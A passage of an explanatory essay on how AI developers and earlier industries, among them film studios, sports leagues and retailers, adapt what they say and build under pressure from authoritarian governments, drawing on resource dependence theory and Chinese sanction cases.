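# How Dependence on Authoritarian Markets Affects What AI Developers Build, Say and Refuse

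## What it means to depend on an authoritarian market

An authoritarian market is a country whose government can restrict a company's access to customers without being effectively checked by courts, the press or elections. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) find some of their customers, investors, data centers and staff in such countries. A company that earns money there has a reason to please the government. It often serves the same product to users in other countries, so the question is when that money changes what the company does for them.

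Film studios, publishers and internet companies dealt with dependence on authoritarian markets long before AI developers did. A company can do business in such a market without depending on it. Some firms operate under authoritarian governments for years and could leave without much harm, while others couldn't risk a dispute with the government even though they earn little there.

### Exposure, dependence and leverage

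Exposure is the revenue, capital, computing power or staff that a company has within a government's reach. Market dependence is exposure so large and so hard to replace that losing it would change the company's plans. Leverage is the government's ability to get concessions by threatening what the company depends on.

Suppose a company that sells a chatbot earns 2 percent of its revenue in a country whose regulator could block the service tomorrow. The company is exposed to that market but doesn't depend on it. If the regulator blocked the service, the company would report a slightly worse quarter and carry on with the same hiring and the same model, so the threat of a block gives the regulator very little leverage. Now suppose the company also agrees to train its next model in a data center in that country. The country still provides 2 percent of its revenue, but the government can now delay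 the product on which the other 98 percent relies. Outsiders who looked only at revenue share, the easiest figure for them to find, would not see this change.

### Where the power comes from

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out the basic logic for states in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Two countries trade because both gain, so both would lose if the trade stopped, but seldom equally. The country that can more easily do without the trade can credibly threaten to end it. Hirschman called this the influence effect. He had in mind Nazi Germany, which in the 1930s made itself the main customer of several small countries in southeastern Europe. Eichengreen (2026), in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, recalls that economists almost entirely ignored the book when it came out, and that it now underlies the field of geoeconomics.

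That field has widened the idea from countries to companies. Debaere (2025), in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade and the New Geoeconomics*, describes governments using economic strength to influence "foreign entities" that they don't directly control. A company can be in the same position as Hirschman's small country. If a foreign AI service disappears from a large market that has good local substitutes, the government there loses little, but the company may lose its main source of growth. If the government badly needs the company's technology, the imbalance shrinks or reverses, and the company has some leverage.

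In the 1978 essay *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman criticized his own earlier argument for considering only the structure of trade. He argued that the weaker side knows it is dependent and has a strong reason to reduce its dependence, while the stronger side is focused on other matters. A company can also reduce its dependence if its managers start early enough.

Resource dependence theory, which comes from organizational research, is the standard account of the company's side of the relationship. In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) argued that organizations tend to do what outsiders want when those outsiders control something the organizations need. How much control a resource gives outsiders depends on how important it is to the organization, who decides how it is allocated and used, and whether the organization can get it elsewhere.

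Importance depends partly on the share of a firm's sales or supplies that passes through the relationship. It also depends on what Pfeffer and Salancik called criticality, which is whether the organization could keep functioning without the resource. A resource can be a tiny part of total costs and still be critical, as Nienhüser (2008) points out in *Resource Dependence Theory*. Electricity, for example, is a small item in most office budgets, but no office can run without it.

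The sociologist Richard Emerson proposed in 1962 that A's dependence on B rises with how much A has invested in goals that B controls, and falls with how easily A can reach those goals elsewhere. He treated B's power over A as equal to that dependence. A company can therefore reduce a government's power over it by wanting the market less, finding other markets, or making itself harder for the government to replace.

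Pfeffer and Salancik added conditions that matter for AI: the company must know what the government wants, the government must be able to see whether the company complied, and complying must not set the company against other parties whose support it needs. An American lab that pleases Beijing may anger Congress, its corporate customers or its own engineers, so its response depends on how strong the government's pull is relative to theirs. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, consider these competing demands the theory's most distinctive insight and the one later researchers most neglected.

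Pfeffer and Salancik reported two studies of firms that sold to governments. In Israel, managers whose firms made a larger share of their sales to the government were willing to give up more return to invest in a development area that the government had created. In the United States, at a time when the law required affirmative action, defense contractors that depended more on government business replied more positively to women who wrote asking about jobs.

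These are correlations, and firms already inclined to cooperate may have won more government work. Both governments were also elected, and they were buying from firms rather than deciding who could sell to the public. Still, the American case is instructive because many people would approve of the result. Dependence moved firms toward what the government wanted, and this can happen whether the request is good or bad.

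Later research is larger in scale but mostly doesn't test whether firms obey demands. Drees and Heugens (2013), in *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*, pooled 147 tests and found support for the theory's main predictions, which concern the alliances, joint ventures, mergers and similar arrangements that firms form to manage their dependence. Nienhüser judges the theory well confirmed overall, but notes that Pfeffer and Salancik described the options and gave examples without deriving the conditions under which an organization complies or resists. Wry and colleagues examined every article in 29 leading journals that cited Pfeffer and Salancik's book between 1978 and 2011, and found that the vast majority cited it only in passing. The theory is therefore a good guide to where pressure will build up, but a much weaker guide to how any particular company will respond.

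It does suggest some slower effects. Giving in once makes further demands more likely, because the other side expects the next one to work too. According to Nienhüser's account of the book, power within an organization goes to the departments that can handle its most critical problems. In a company that needs a foreign government's goodwill, that could be the team that knows the officials. Outsiders who control resources also influence who gets the top jobs. A company could change course in this way over several years without receiving any orders.

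### What makes a market authoritarian

Two sets of ratings are widely used. Freedom House, a research and advocacy group in Washington, gives each country up to 40 points for political rights and up to 60 for civil liberties, and sorts countries into Free, Partly Free and Not Free. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1. The electoral half of the concept covers clean elections and freedom of expression, media and association. The liberal half covers civil liberties, the rule of law, and whether courts and the legislature can restrain the executive.

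V-Dem also sorts countries into four types. The counts below are for the end of 2025 and come from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

| Type | What sets it apart | Countries | Share of world population | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No meaningful multiparty elections for national office | 35 | 28% | China, Saudi Arabia |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections that fall short of free and fair | 57 | 46% | India, Türkiye |
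| Electoral democracy | Free and fair elections, weaker checks on the executive | 56 | 19% | Brazil, United States |
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair elections plus effective courts and legislature | 31 | 7% | Australia, Japan |

By this count, 74 percent of people, about 6 billion, live in autocracies. No company with global ambitions can avoid all of these countries, and they are not much alike. The University of Technology Sydney's *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026) lists Singapore, Vietnam, India and China among them, and describes autocracy as power in the hands of one person, which is a poor description of India or Singapore. V-Dem's researchers built their index to measure democracy, so a company assessing its own risk has to look at the parts relevant to that risk, above all those covering the courts and the press.

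Democracies regulate speech too, and companies there also obey laws they dislike. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 made large platforms delete plainly illegal posts within 24 hours or risk heavy fines. But the act defined "illegal" by listing sections of the criminal code, so a lawyer could say in advance roughly what it covered. When parliament extended the law, Google sued, won part of the case in a Cologne court in 2022, and went on doing business in Germany.

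China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values." A lawyer can't list every answer that would breach this requirement. Officials decide what the phrase means and which services may operate, and a company that disagrees has no independent court to turn to. In practice, then, authoritarian markets differ from others in how much discretion officials have, how vague the rules are, and how weak the right of appeal is. When all three work against a company, its sensible course is to avoid anything close to a possible breach, which restricts users' speech more than the written rule does.

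One objection is that the line between democracies and autocracies has blurred, and V-Dem's own figures support it. Nord and colleagues place 21 countries in a "grey zone" where measurement error could put them on either side, so the true number of autocracies could be from 84 to 105. They find that the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in over 50 years, and that its score for legislative checks on the president fell by a third in one year. They also report that media self-censorship, where outlets hold back because they expect punishment, is growing in 39 countries, including Britain and the United States. This is awkward for American AI companies because the US government has more of their staff, money and computers within reach than any other government does.

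The objection is right about the labels, and it is a good reason to ask the same questions about Washington as about Beijing. The questions are still useful. One can check case by case whether a court can overturn a decision, whether newspapers can report it and whether voters can remove the people who made it, and the answers still differ enormously between countries. Nord and colleagues find that elections in the United States remain largely unaffected so far, while they place China among the lowest-scoring countries in the world. The more practical concern for companies is that a country's category can change, as Bangladesh's did when it dropped into the closed category in 2025. A company that signs a long lease on a data center is therefore betting on what the host government will be like years from now.

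### Speech choices and safety choices

A speech choice is a decision about what a company, its staff or its products say, show, omit or decline to answer. An AI developer makes one, for example, when it decides whether its chatbot will describe the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and whether users in Toronto and Shanghai will get the same description.

A safety choice is a decision that affects harm from a product: whom to serve, which abuse to stop, what to test and what to disclose. If a lab finds a police agency using its model to sort through dissidents' private messages, closing the account is a safety choice, and so is leaving it open. Some safety choices are also choices about what to say publicly. If the lab publishes a report naming the agency, it warns other people who may be at risk and also says something a government would rather not hear.

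The two kinds differ in how easy they are to observe. A journalist can put the Tiananmen question to a chatbot in ten languages and print the answers, and a government official can run the same check. The government can therefore see whether it got what it wanted, which is one of Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions for compliance. An investigation that a lab never opened leaves almost no trace outside the company. Evidence about speech should therefore be much better than evidence about safety, even if the pressure on both is equal.

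### Four ways for an AI lab to be exposed

An AI lab can be exposed to an authoritarian government through sales, capital, computing power, and staff or data in the country. Labs differ in which of these they have, and each gives the government a different kind of leverage.

The most familiar form of dependence is on sales. A government can block an app, withhold a license or tell state bodies to buy from someone else. The loss comes quickly, but a lab with customers in many countries can often absorb it. A lab becomes dependent on sales to one country when they account for a large share of its revenue, or of the growth it has promised investors.

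Investment gives a state influence more slowly. If a sovereign wealth fund (an investment fund owned by a state) buys a stake in a lab, the state can't easily take back money that the lab has already spent. Its influence comes from the lab's need for money in the next funding round, and frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, need very large rounds. Losing the fund is an inconvenience if other investors are waiting, but if they aren't, the fund can influence the lab's decisions without holding a board seat or a majority of the shares.

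Computing power is harder to replace than either. A data center sits on land that a government controls and draws electricity from a grid that the government regulates. The lab can't move the building, and a substitute can take years to build. The Gulf monarchies, which Nord and colleagues place among the most autocratic countries, have both money to invest and energy to sell, so a lab could come to depend on one of their governments for both capital and computing power.

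Having staff and data in an authoritarian country exposes a company to risks that concern people more than money. Police can question or detain employees, and officials can demand the records on a local server. Financial accounts don't measure this exposure. Even a small office that brings in no revenue may make a chief executive hesitate before publishing something.

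## How governments turn market access into pressure

A government that controls access to customers can usually pressure a company without shutting it out completely. It can delay one permit, inspect a few shops or encourage a boycott, then ease off once it gets what it wants. Most of the evidence comes from China, whose government has used these methods often enough for researchers to count the cases.

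*Just Do It* (2024), a study of Chinese economic sanctions, lists 31 episodes between 1990 and 2023. In 27 of them China imposed the sanction without acknowledging it. The other four were open threats against American companies over arms sales to Taiwan, and China didn't follow through on those.

The study's explanation is mostly legal. World Trade Organization rules let a country restrict trade to protect its essential security interests. China can argue that this exception covers sanctions over weapons for Taiwan. It can hardly argue the same for sanctions over a foreign leader meeting the Dalai Lama, so it denies imposing any. A government that plans to deny a punishment can't easily threaten it beforehand, so it has to act first and let the target and other observers work out why. The study draws on Chinese legal scholarship, government documents and interviews with former officials.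 These are good evidence of how Chinese analysts reason about sanctions, but weaker evidence of what the leadership intended in any one episode.

### The channels

Licences and quotas are the quietest way to apply pressure. The pressure comes from a ministry, a customs office or a state-owned buyer, and the company loses future sales. After President Nicolas Sarkozy of France met the Dalai Lama in December 2008, China froze and delayed orders for Airbus aircraft and cited the economic environment, a plausible explanation during a financial crisis. During the tariff war of April 2025, Beijing cut imports of Hollywood films, which were already subject to a quota, and told airlines to stop taking Boeing jets, according to *China's sanctions gambit* (Bohman, Wong and Ferguson, 2025).

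Governments can also use licences to hold back supplies. China began to require export licences for seven rare earth elements that spring, and by early June officials had approved only a small fraction of the applications. Some observers blamed a backlog, while several European Union officials suspected coercion. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish a backlog from deliberate delay, so a government can easily deny that it is using licences to apply pressure.

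A government can't deny issuing a legal order, but it can misstate its reasons. In 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips made by the American company Micron. Officials cited a cybersecurity review, but *Sveriges sårbarhet för Kinas ekonomiska sanktioner* (Bohman and Pårup, 2025), a report on Sweden's vulnerability to Chinese sanctions, points out that the ban followed new American limits on China's chip industry. In February 2025 China put the clothing group PVH and the biotechnology company Illumina on its Unreliable Entity List, which exposes companies to fines and limits on trade and investment.

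Some orders also put a company in conflict with another government. On May 2, 2026, China's commerce ministry issued its first "blocking order," which forbids compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese oil refineries. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* notes that banks and insurers with operations in China can't obey both governments.

Officials can also enforce ordinary rules selectively. The Washington think tank CNAS (2018) listed this among the methods Beijing prefers because they have no legal connection to the political dispute. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defense system, the South Korean conglomerate Lotte faced tax audits, surprise inspections and forced closures of shops and factories in China. An investigation can be useful to a government even if it never ends. Bohman and colleagues describe the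 open antitrust cases against Nvidia, Google and DuPont as latent threats that Beijing can activate when it chooses.

Blocking a website or an app cuts a company off from customers within hours. Usually the internet regulator does this, or a Chinese platform does it on its own initiative. A block at the national firewall comes without notice or explanation and can look like a technical fault, but some blocks are public. In January 2018 the hotel chain Marriott sent customers a questionnaire that listed Tibet and Taiwan as countries. According to the Lowy Institute, Chinese authorities investigated the company for a possible breach of the cybersecurity law, and Shanghai's internet regulator made it close its Chinese website and app for a week. Marriott apologized and dismissed an employee in Nebraska who had used a company account to like a post by a Tibetan group.

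A government can encourage a consumer boycott and still say that its citizens are free to shop where they please, because the public appears to act alone. In China, party and state bodies supported the boycott of the Swedish clothing retailer H&M. On March 22, 2021, the European Union, the United States and others sanctioned Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang, where China is accused of using Uyghur forced labor. Two days later, the Communist Youth League attacked H&M online for an earlier statement about Xinjiang cotton. The next day, a commerce ministry spokesperson defended the cotton as "pure and flawless" (Human Rights Watch, 2021).

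China's main online marketplaces then removed H&M's products. According to CHOICE's *Chinese Consumer Boycotts May Have Abated*, China had been H&M's fourth-largest market but fell out of its top ten within six months. The company closed about 140 shops, partly because of pandemic restrictions. Its store on the shopping site Tmall reopened in August 2022, almost a year and a half after the boycott began. Losses can last longer. When Chinese consumers turned against Japanese cars during a territorial dispute in 2012, the drop in Japanese brands' market share lasted well beyond the protests, especially in cities that had seen street demonstrations.

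Police can pressure a company through its local staff. In March 2023, Chinese police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that checks the backgrounds of business partners, and detained five Chinese employees. Mintz could not confirm that all five were free until two years later. Recorded Future (2023), a security company, judged that China now placed national security above economic development and that its police were moving against even "once-accepted industries." The government can describe any such arrest as routine law enforcement, and without independent courts the employer has little chance of disproving this.

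### Why vague rules produce more caution

The American sinologist Perry Link's 2002 essay *The Anaconda in the Chandelier*, republished by ChinaFile, gives the best-known account of how the Chinese Communist Party induces self-censorship. Link wrote that Soviet censors issued handbooks of forbidden phrases and employed a large bureaucracy to enforce them, while the Chinese party left each writer and editor to judge the risk. He compared the party's authority to a giant snake coiled in an overhead chandelier. The snake rarely moves, and its silent message is "You yourself decide." The people below adjust their behavior and come to see this as natural. In a 2024 talk in Taipei, Link said the image came from his own unease when speaking with party officials (Taipei Times, 2024).

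Link saw four advantages in a vague accusation. It frightens more people, since anyone might be guilty of the same thing. It makes each of them give up more, since they don't know which of their activities caused the trouble. A prisoner who has to guess the charge may confess to something the police didn't know. And officials can punish whomever they like and find a legal reason afterwards.

His most telling example is a young professor who canceled a research trip to China in 2001 after two other scholars were arrested. She studied the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907. She didn't think her topic would cause trouble, but she had no idea what would, and she could have made the trip if the rules had been clear, even if they were harsh.

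Link wrote that the main threat to businesses is exclusion from China's huge potential market, and that this threat seemed to work even better on them than visa refusals did on scholars. When Li Shaomin, a former AT&T employee, was arrested, his old colleagues asked the company to help free him. Its public relations office replied that it would not be appropriate to take an active role in publicizing the case. Two executives at an investment firm flew to Beijing with one of their analysts to apologize after Chinese officials found a report on a state oil company too negative.

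These are anecdotes, and Link acknowledged that the extent of self-censorship is hard to measure, because people don't like to admit to it and may not notice it in themselves. Officials can be specific, though, when they want a particular thing from a particular person. Link described an American who had worked on *The Tiananmen Papers*, a collection of leaked documents about the 1989 massacre, and who asked why he couldn't get a visa. An official replied in writing that the problem was the lack of certain apologies.

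*Just Do It* offers a different reason for officials to be vague, which is to avoid trouble under trade law. Both explanations could be true. A company that doesn't know what is allowed will be cautious whether officials meant to frighten it or only to protect themselves.

### The company's calculation

Suppose a company is deciding whether to drop something that a government may dislike, such as a scene in a film or an answer from a chatbot. On purely financial grounds, it gives way when

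p × L > C

Here p is the chance of retaliation if the company refuses, L is the profit at stake and C is the cost of giving way. The profit at stake is

L = revenue × market's share of revenue × margin × years lost

A company shut out of a market loses the profit on its sales there. That profit is a large share of the revenue for films, games and software, because they cost about the same to make whether or not one more country buys them.

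If a company earns 10 percent of its $40 billion annual revenue in the market in question, at a 50 percent margin, and retaliation would shut it out for two years, then L is $4 billion. Even a 5 percent chance of retaliation makes the expected loss $200 million, so a concession that costs $50 million is worth making. With the other numbers unchanged, the company breaks even when the market provides 2.5 percent of its revenue, and above that share it gives way. If the share stays at 10 percent, the company breaks even when the chance of retaliation is 1.25 percent, so a manager who is nearly sure that nothing will happen can still have a financial reason to give in.

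We can put Link's point about vagueness in the same terms. Suppose a regulator objects to two topics out of 20, dropping any topic costs this company $50 million, and covering a forbidden one means certain exclusion. If the regulator names the two topics, the company drops them and keeps the other 18. If the regulator keeps the list secret, each topic has a 10 percent chance of being on it. The expected loss from keeping just one topic is $400 million, so the company drops all 20, ten times as many as the regulator objects to.

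The formula treats each demand as if it were the last. But concessions tend to invite further demands, as resource dependence theory predicts, and each new one can look worth accepting on its own. Five concessions that cost $50 million each add up to $250 million, more than the $200 million the company could have expected to lose by refusing the first demand, assuming that refusal would have settled the matter. Other governments can also see what the company accepted and ask for the same.

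The calculation also leaves out principle. Some companies won't do certain things at any price, so they never make the calculation. C could in theory include the effect of a staff revolt, but managers have to estimate that in advance and may badly underestimate it.

The formula also assumes that giving way eliminates the risk of punishment. p should be the amount by which an apology lowers the risk if a company that apologizes might still be punished. If an apology cuts the chance of retaliation in the example from 5 percent to 4 percent, it is worth $40 million, and the company shouldn't pay $50 million for it.

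### Basketball, video games and tennis

Three disputes in sport and gaming, two of them in the same week, allow a rough test. On October 4, 2019, Daryl Morey, general manager of the Houston Rockets basketball team, tweeted an image with the words "Fight for freedom, stand with Hong Kong." He soon deleted it. The Chinese Basketball Association, the state broadcaster CCTV and other partners cut ties with the Rockets, according to Quartz. Chinese sponsors of the National Basketball Association (NBA), including the fast-food chain Dicos, suspended or canceled their partnerships, according to *The anatomy of a Chinese boycott* (Pak, 2019).

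The NBA first called the offense to Chinese fans regrettable, and American politicians of both parties criticized it for that. Its commissioner, Adam Silver, then said the league would not regulate what its employees said, and CCTV dropped its broadcasts of two exhibition games the league was about to play in China. Silver later said Chinese officials had asked him to fire Morey and he had refused. China's foreign ministry denied making the request.

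In February 2020, NBA commissioner Adam Silver estimated the league's loss at probably less than $400 million, or up to about 5 percent of a year's revenue. CCTV showed a game in October 2020 but didn't resume regular broadcasts until March 2022. The league didn't play in China again until October 2025, when the Brooklyn Nets and the Phoenix Suns played two games in Macao.

Retaliation had already begun when the NBA refused to fire Morey, so its probability no longer mattered much. The league had to decide whether avoiding a loss of several hundred million dollars justified dismissing him, while its players, its home audience and Congress watched. It could also expect China to let it return eventually, because Chinese fans had no good substitute for NBA basketball. *International norms clash with China's consumer nationalism*, a study of four political boycotts, groups the league with H&M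 as organizations that did not reverse their positions. The cosmetics brand Lancôme and the airline Cathay Pacific reversed theirs. Cathay was in a much weaker position than the league because it is based in Hong Kong and many of its routes cross mainland airspace.

Blizzard Entertainment, an American game company, gave way before anyone is known to have asked it to. On October 6, 2019, two days after Morey's tweet, a Hong Kong player named Ng Wai Chung, known as Blitzchung, wore a gas mask in an interview after a tournament match and called for the liberation of Hong Kong. On October 8 Blizzard banned him for a year, withheld his prize money, reportedly $10,000, and dropped the two commentators who had interviewed him. It relied on a rule as vague as any in Link's essay, which prohibited acts that offended part of the public or damaged Blizzard's image and made Blizzard the sole judge of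 what counted.

Some employees walked out, players called for a boycott, and members of Congress from both parties wrote to the parent company, Activision Blizzard. Within days Blizzard restored the prize money, halved the ban to six months, and insisted that its relationships in China had not influenced its decision. Its president apologized on November 1 for acting too quickly but left the reduced ban in place.

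Activision Blizzard later disclosed that its main licensing agreements in China had brought in about 3 percent of its 2021 revenue of $8.8 billion, or roughly $260 million. At a 50 percent profit margin, losing that revenue for two years would also have cost the company about $260 million. If the chance of retaliation was 5 percent, the company should have been willing to give up only $13 million to avoid it, and the protests and the damage to its reputation may well have cost more than that. But Blizzard's managers had just watched Chinese broadcasters cut off the Rockets and may have thought the chance was closer to 50 percent. China's unannounced sanctions depend on onlookers drawing this kind of lesson. Blizzard also didn't secure the market for long, since most of its games went offline in China in January 2023 after a commercial dispute with its local partner and returned only in 2024.

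The Women's Tennis Association (WTA) took the hardest line of the three. On November 2, 2021, the Chinese player Peng Shuai wrote online that a former vice premier, Zhang Gaoli, had pressured her into sex. Censors removed the post within about half an hour, and she disappeared from public view for more than two weeks. The WTA asked for a full investigation and a chance to speak with her freely. On December 1 it suspended all its tournaments in China, including Hong Kong. The WTA had much to lose, since China had hosted nine of its events in 2019, with about $30 million in prize money, and Shenzhen had a ten-year agreement to stage the season-ending finals.

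This case fits the formula poorly, because the organization that seemed to depend most on China gave up the most. Timing partly explains this, since pandemic controls kept the tour out of China from early 2020 through 2022, so the suspension cost little at first. China lifted its controls around the end of 2022. On April 13, 2023, the WTA announced that it would return that September, though it had secured neither the investigation nor the meeting. It said that its players and tournaments would otherwise pay an extraordinary price. The WTA had kept to its principle for 16 months and gave it up soon after L became large again. From 2024 it held its finals in Riyadh, with more than $15 million in prize money, replacing some of the Chinese money with money from another authoritarian market.

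Because nobody can observe C, an outsider can choose a value for it that makes the formula fit almost any of these outcomes. A better test is to find cases in which C changes while L stays about the same.

### The record of consumer boycotts

*Purchasing with the Party* (Bohman and Pårup, 2022), a study from the largely government-funded Swedish National China Centre, compiled Chinese consumer boycotts of foreign companies from 2008 to 2021. It found 90, according to Chinascope's *Chinese Government Organized Boycotts against Western Companies*, including 27 against American companies and 11 each against Japanese and French ones. The Japan Times (2022) reported that at least 78 took place from 2016 on, with a peak in 2019.

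More than 80 percent of companies apologized when the complaint was about territory, such as a map or label that treated Taiwan as a country. Only about a quarter expressed regret when the complaint was about their stance on Xinjiang. The profit at stake in China doesn't obviously differ between the two, but apologizing over Xinjiang risks more backlash at home. Few Western customers notice how a company labels Taiwan, whereas an apology over Xinjiang can look like an excuse for forced labor, and some Western parliaments have called China's treatment of the Uyghurs genocide. Walmart apologized in 2018 for a sign in one of its Chinese stores that listed Taiwan as a country of origin. It didn't apologize in 2021, when social media users accused it of removing products made in Xinjiang. The formula predicts this pattern, which suggests that pressure from home can offset pressure from abroad.

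Whether apologies help is much less clear. Hugo Boss apologized over Xinjiang and Burberry declined to comment, and neither saw a significant drop in sales. Some Chinese users then called Hugo Boss two-faced. Pårup told The Japan Times that an apology "isn't a safe bet" and that companies may do best to stay out of the public eye, which amounts to advising them to censor themselves early.

The researchers found evidence of state support in nearly a third of the boycotts. Pårup thought the true share was probably higher, which is likely, given how much effort the government puts into deniability. But officials didn't necessarily start the other two-thirds, since nationalist consumers can act without instructions, and the government sometimes restrains them. Pårup wrote in the CHOICE article that few boycotts had followed the one against H&M by late 2022, and she gave two possible reasons: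 censors had silenced some of the loudest nationalists before a party congress, and companies had grown more reluctant to touch sensitive subjects. If the second reason is right, a fall in boycotts could mean the pressure was working better than before.

Apology rates are a poor measure of how often companies give in to pressure. Nearly half of the companies in the dataset made no public apology, but some of them made other concessions. Inditex, which owns Zara, withdrew a statement about forced labor when the boycotts began. A company that dropped a sensitive subject before anyone complained would not appear on a list of boycotts.

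Newer datasets cover sanctions of every kind. *Measuring Chinese economic sanctions 1949–2020* (Zhang and Shanks, 2025) extends the record back to the founding of the People's Republic. The China Sanctions Monitor, which Bohman and colleagues introduced in 2025, lists more than 200 individual sanctions from 2010 to 2025 and separates formal sanctions from informal ones. The Chinese government openly ties formal sanctions to political or security aims and bases them on laws written for that purpose. It denies informal sanctions or explains them in some other way. Formal sanctions appear to have overtaken informal ones in 2023 and have stayed ahead since.

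This seems to conflict with *Just Do It*, in which every sanction China carried out was unacknowledged, but the two studies count different things. *Just Do It* treats a whole dispute with a country as one episode and records how it began, while the Monitor counts each measure separately. Many of the recent formal measures are listings of American defense companies that sell little in China. A consumer company is still more likely to face a boycott or an inspection than a published order.

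According to Bohman and Pårup's report on Sweden, boycotts and other informal measures have mostly affected clothing, food, retail and entertainment companies, while formal restrictions have targeted high technology, such as semiconductors, and American defense firms. China has largely spared makers of machinery and other industrial goods, perhaps because its own exports and industrial development rely on them. The German think tank Merics likewise found that companies that invest heavily, create jobs and bring advanced technology face a lower risk. H&M suffered more than Nike, although both had spoken out about Xinjiang, perhaps because H&M had been growing slowly and Chinese shoppers had plenty of alternatives. By these standards, China would lose little by targeting a foreign chatbot, since it brings few local jobs and has strong Chinese rivals.

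## How film and television companies edit in advance

American film studios have had three decades to learn what Chinese officials will accept. In November 1994, *The Fugitive* became the first major American film to reach cinemas in mainland China since 1949, according to China Daily's *World's largest movie markets hit it big* (2026). Studios now sometimes change a film before any censor has seen it. They rarely make a separate version for each country, so viewers outside China often get the changed version too.

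### How a foreign film enters China

PEN America, an American writers' organization that campaigns for free expression, published the fullest account of China's film censorship system, *Made in Hollywood, Censored by Beijing*, in 2020. Since 2018, the censors have answered to the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department. Two state-owned companies, China Film Group and Huaxia, distribute almost everything that Chinese cinemas show.

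Films that enter China under its annual quota get the best terms, because their studios receive a share of ticket sales. China admitted ten such films a year from 1994 and 20 after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In February 2012 it agreed with the United States to admit 34. The studios' share also rose, from 13 percent to 25 (Adler and Fuchs 2022, *Globalization and Heterogeneity*). Studios keep about 50 percent at home and 40 percent in many other countries. *Avengers: Endgame* sold $614 million of tickets in China in 2019, so a 25 percent share would have been about $154 million.

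Other films enter China for a flat fee, and their foreign producers get no share of ticket sales. Independent producers make most of these deals. The Lowy Institute counted 82 flat-fee films in 2019, up from 29 in 2015. A studio can also avoid the quota by making a film jointly with a Chinese company, but then officials supervise the project from the start.

Officials let in 42 revenue-sharing films in 2018, more than the quota allowed, and Caixin Global's *China Turns Blind Eye to Quota-Busting Foreign Film Imports* (2018) reported that they had been quietly exceeding the limit since 2016. They never promised to continue, so a studio couldn't count on getting one of the extra places.

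Every film imported into China needs the censors' approval. China's 2016 film law bans, among other things, content that harms "national dignity, honor or interests." Officials usually state their objections by telephone or in person, which leaves no record for other filmmakers to learn from. "There's no document, no checklist," one producer told PEN America. Approved films can still be pulled. Censors passed Quentin Tarantino's *Django Unchained*, but cinemas pulled it after screenings had begun, and nobody gave a public reason.

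Officials then choose the release date, the number of screens and how much advertising the distributor may buy. If a film opens in China weeks after the rest of the world, pirated copies arrive first and interest fades. Wu, Weinberg and Ho report in *Act global, protect local* that half of foreign films reach China at least four weeks after their American release. A cooperative studio may do better. The makers of *Iron Man 3* (2013) filmed partly in Beijing and let regulators visit the set, according to people who spoke anonymously to The New York Times. The film got a good release date and a promotional slot in the state broadcaster's New Year gala.

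### Why studios edit at the script stage

A writer can change a villain's nationality in a script in a few days. After filming, the same change requires digital effects or new scenes, and if it follows a censor's objection, the film may also miss its release date.

Suppose a studio expects $200 million in Chinese ticket sales, of which it would keep $50 million. An edit that costs $20,000 at the script stage pays for itself if it raises the chance of approval by 0.04 percentage points. The same edit might cost $1 million with digital effects, and would then have to raise the chance by 2 points. If it required $20 million of reshoots, it would have to raise the chance by 40 points. Because script edits cost so little, almost any risk of rejection justifies them, so a studio that edits early will remove many things that no censor would have objected to.

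Studios routinely edit in advance. Producers told PEN America that consultants listen to story pitches and attend early screenings to spot possible problems, while Chinese distributors and marketing firms pass on what they hear from officials.

A studio can also have money at stake in China beyond the film itself. Disney owns a large minority stake in Shanghai Disneyland, which cost more than $5.5 billion to build, and Universal's resort in Beijing cost a reported $6.5 billion. Stanley Rosen, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, warned that a small independent film never meant for China can hurt the same company's blockbuster there.

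In 1997, Hollywood released three films that angered Beijing. *Kundun* and *Seven Years in Tibet* were about China's takeover of Tibet, and *Red Corner* was about China's courts. China barred the companies that made them from doing business there for five years. The Chinese film market was then about the size of Peru's, according to Rosen, so the immediate loss was small. But Disney hoped to earn revenue in China later. To protect it, Disney's chief executive, Michael Eisner, apologized to the Chinese premier for *Kundun* in October 1998, at a meeting about the company's plans to expand in China.

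Individuals apologized too. Jean-Jacques Annaud, who directed *Seven Years in Tibet*, posted a letter in Chinese in 2009 affirming that Tibet was part of China, and then directed *Wolf Totem*, a French-Chinese production. He later said that "no one important" had asked for the letter. Brad Pitt, who starred in *Seven Years in Tibet*, was promoting films in China again by 2014 without any known apology, so filmmakers could only guess what would get them forgiven.

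### What PEN America could document

PEN America drew on published reporting, leaked emails, and two rounds of interviews with producers, writers and financiers, in late 2019 and spring 2020. Most interviewees insisted on anonymity, and even then they often talked in generalities. The five major studios and their trade association declined to comment or didn't reply.

The study shows that several studios changed films with China in mind, and that people across the industry regarded this as normal. It doesn't show how common the practice is, because it has no count of films that studios considered changing but left alone. Its interviewees weren't a random sample, and the organization behind it campaigns against censorship, which gives it a reason to stress the worst cases. The study acknowledges that an exhaustive list of edits is impossible, and that outsiders often can't tell whether a studio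 was trying to please Chinese officials or Chinese audiences.

The evidence that studios edit in advance varies widely in strength from film to film. The best comes from emails that hackers stole from Sony in 2014, because the executives were explaining their reasons to each other and didn't expect outsiders to read them. The emails show them deciding to drop a shot from the comedy *Pixels* (2015) in which aliens bring down part of the Great Wall, because it might hurt the film's chances in China. One executive wrote that Sony should cut the shot from every country's version, since bloggers would otherwise compare the versions and notice that Sony had altered the film "just to pacify that market." However, the emails don't show that a Chinese official asked for anything.

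The makers of *Red Dawn* (2012), a remake of a Cold War film about a Soviet invasion of America, filmed it with Chinese invaders and then turned them into North Koreans, partly by digitally replacing flags and insignia. The change reportedly cost less than $1 million. They also dropped the remake's original premise, that China was repossessing the United States over unpaid debts, which had helped the plot make sense.

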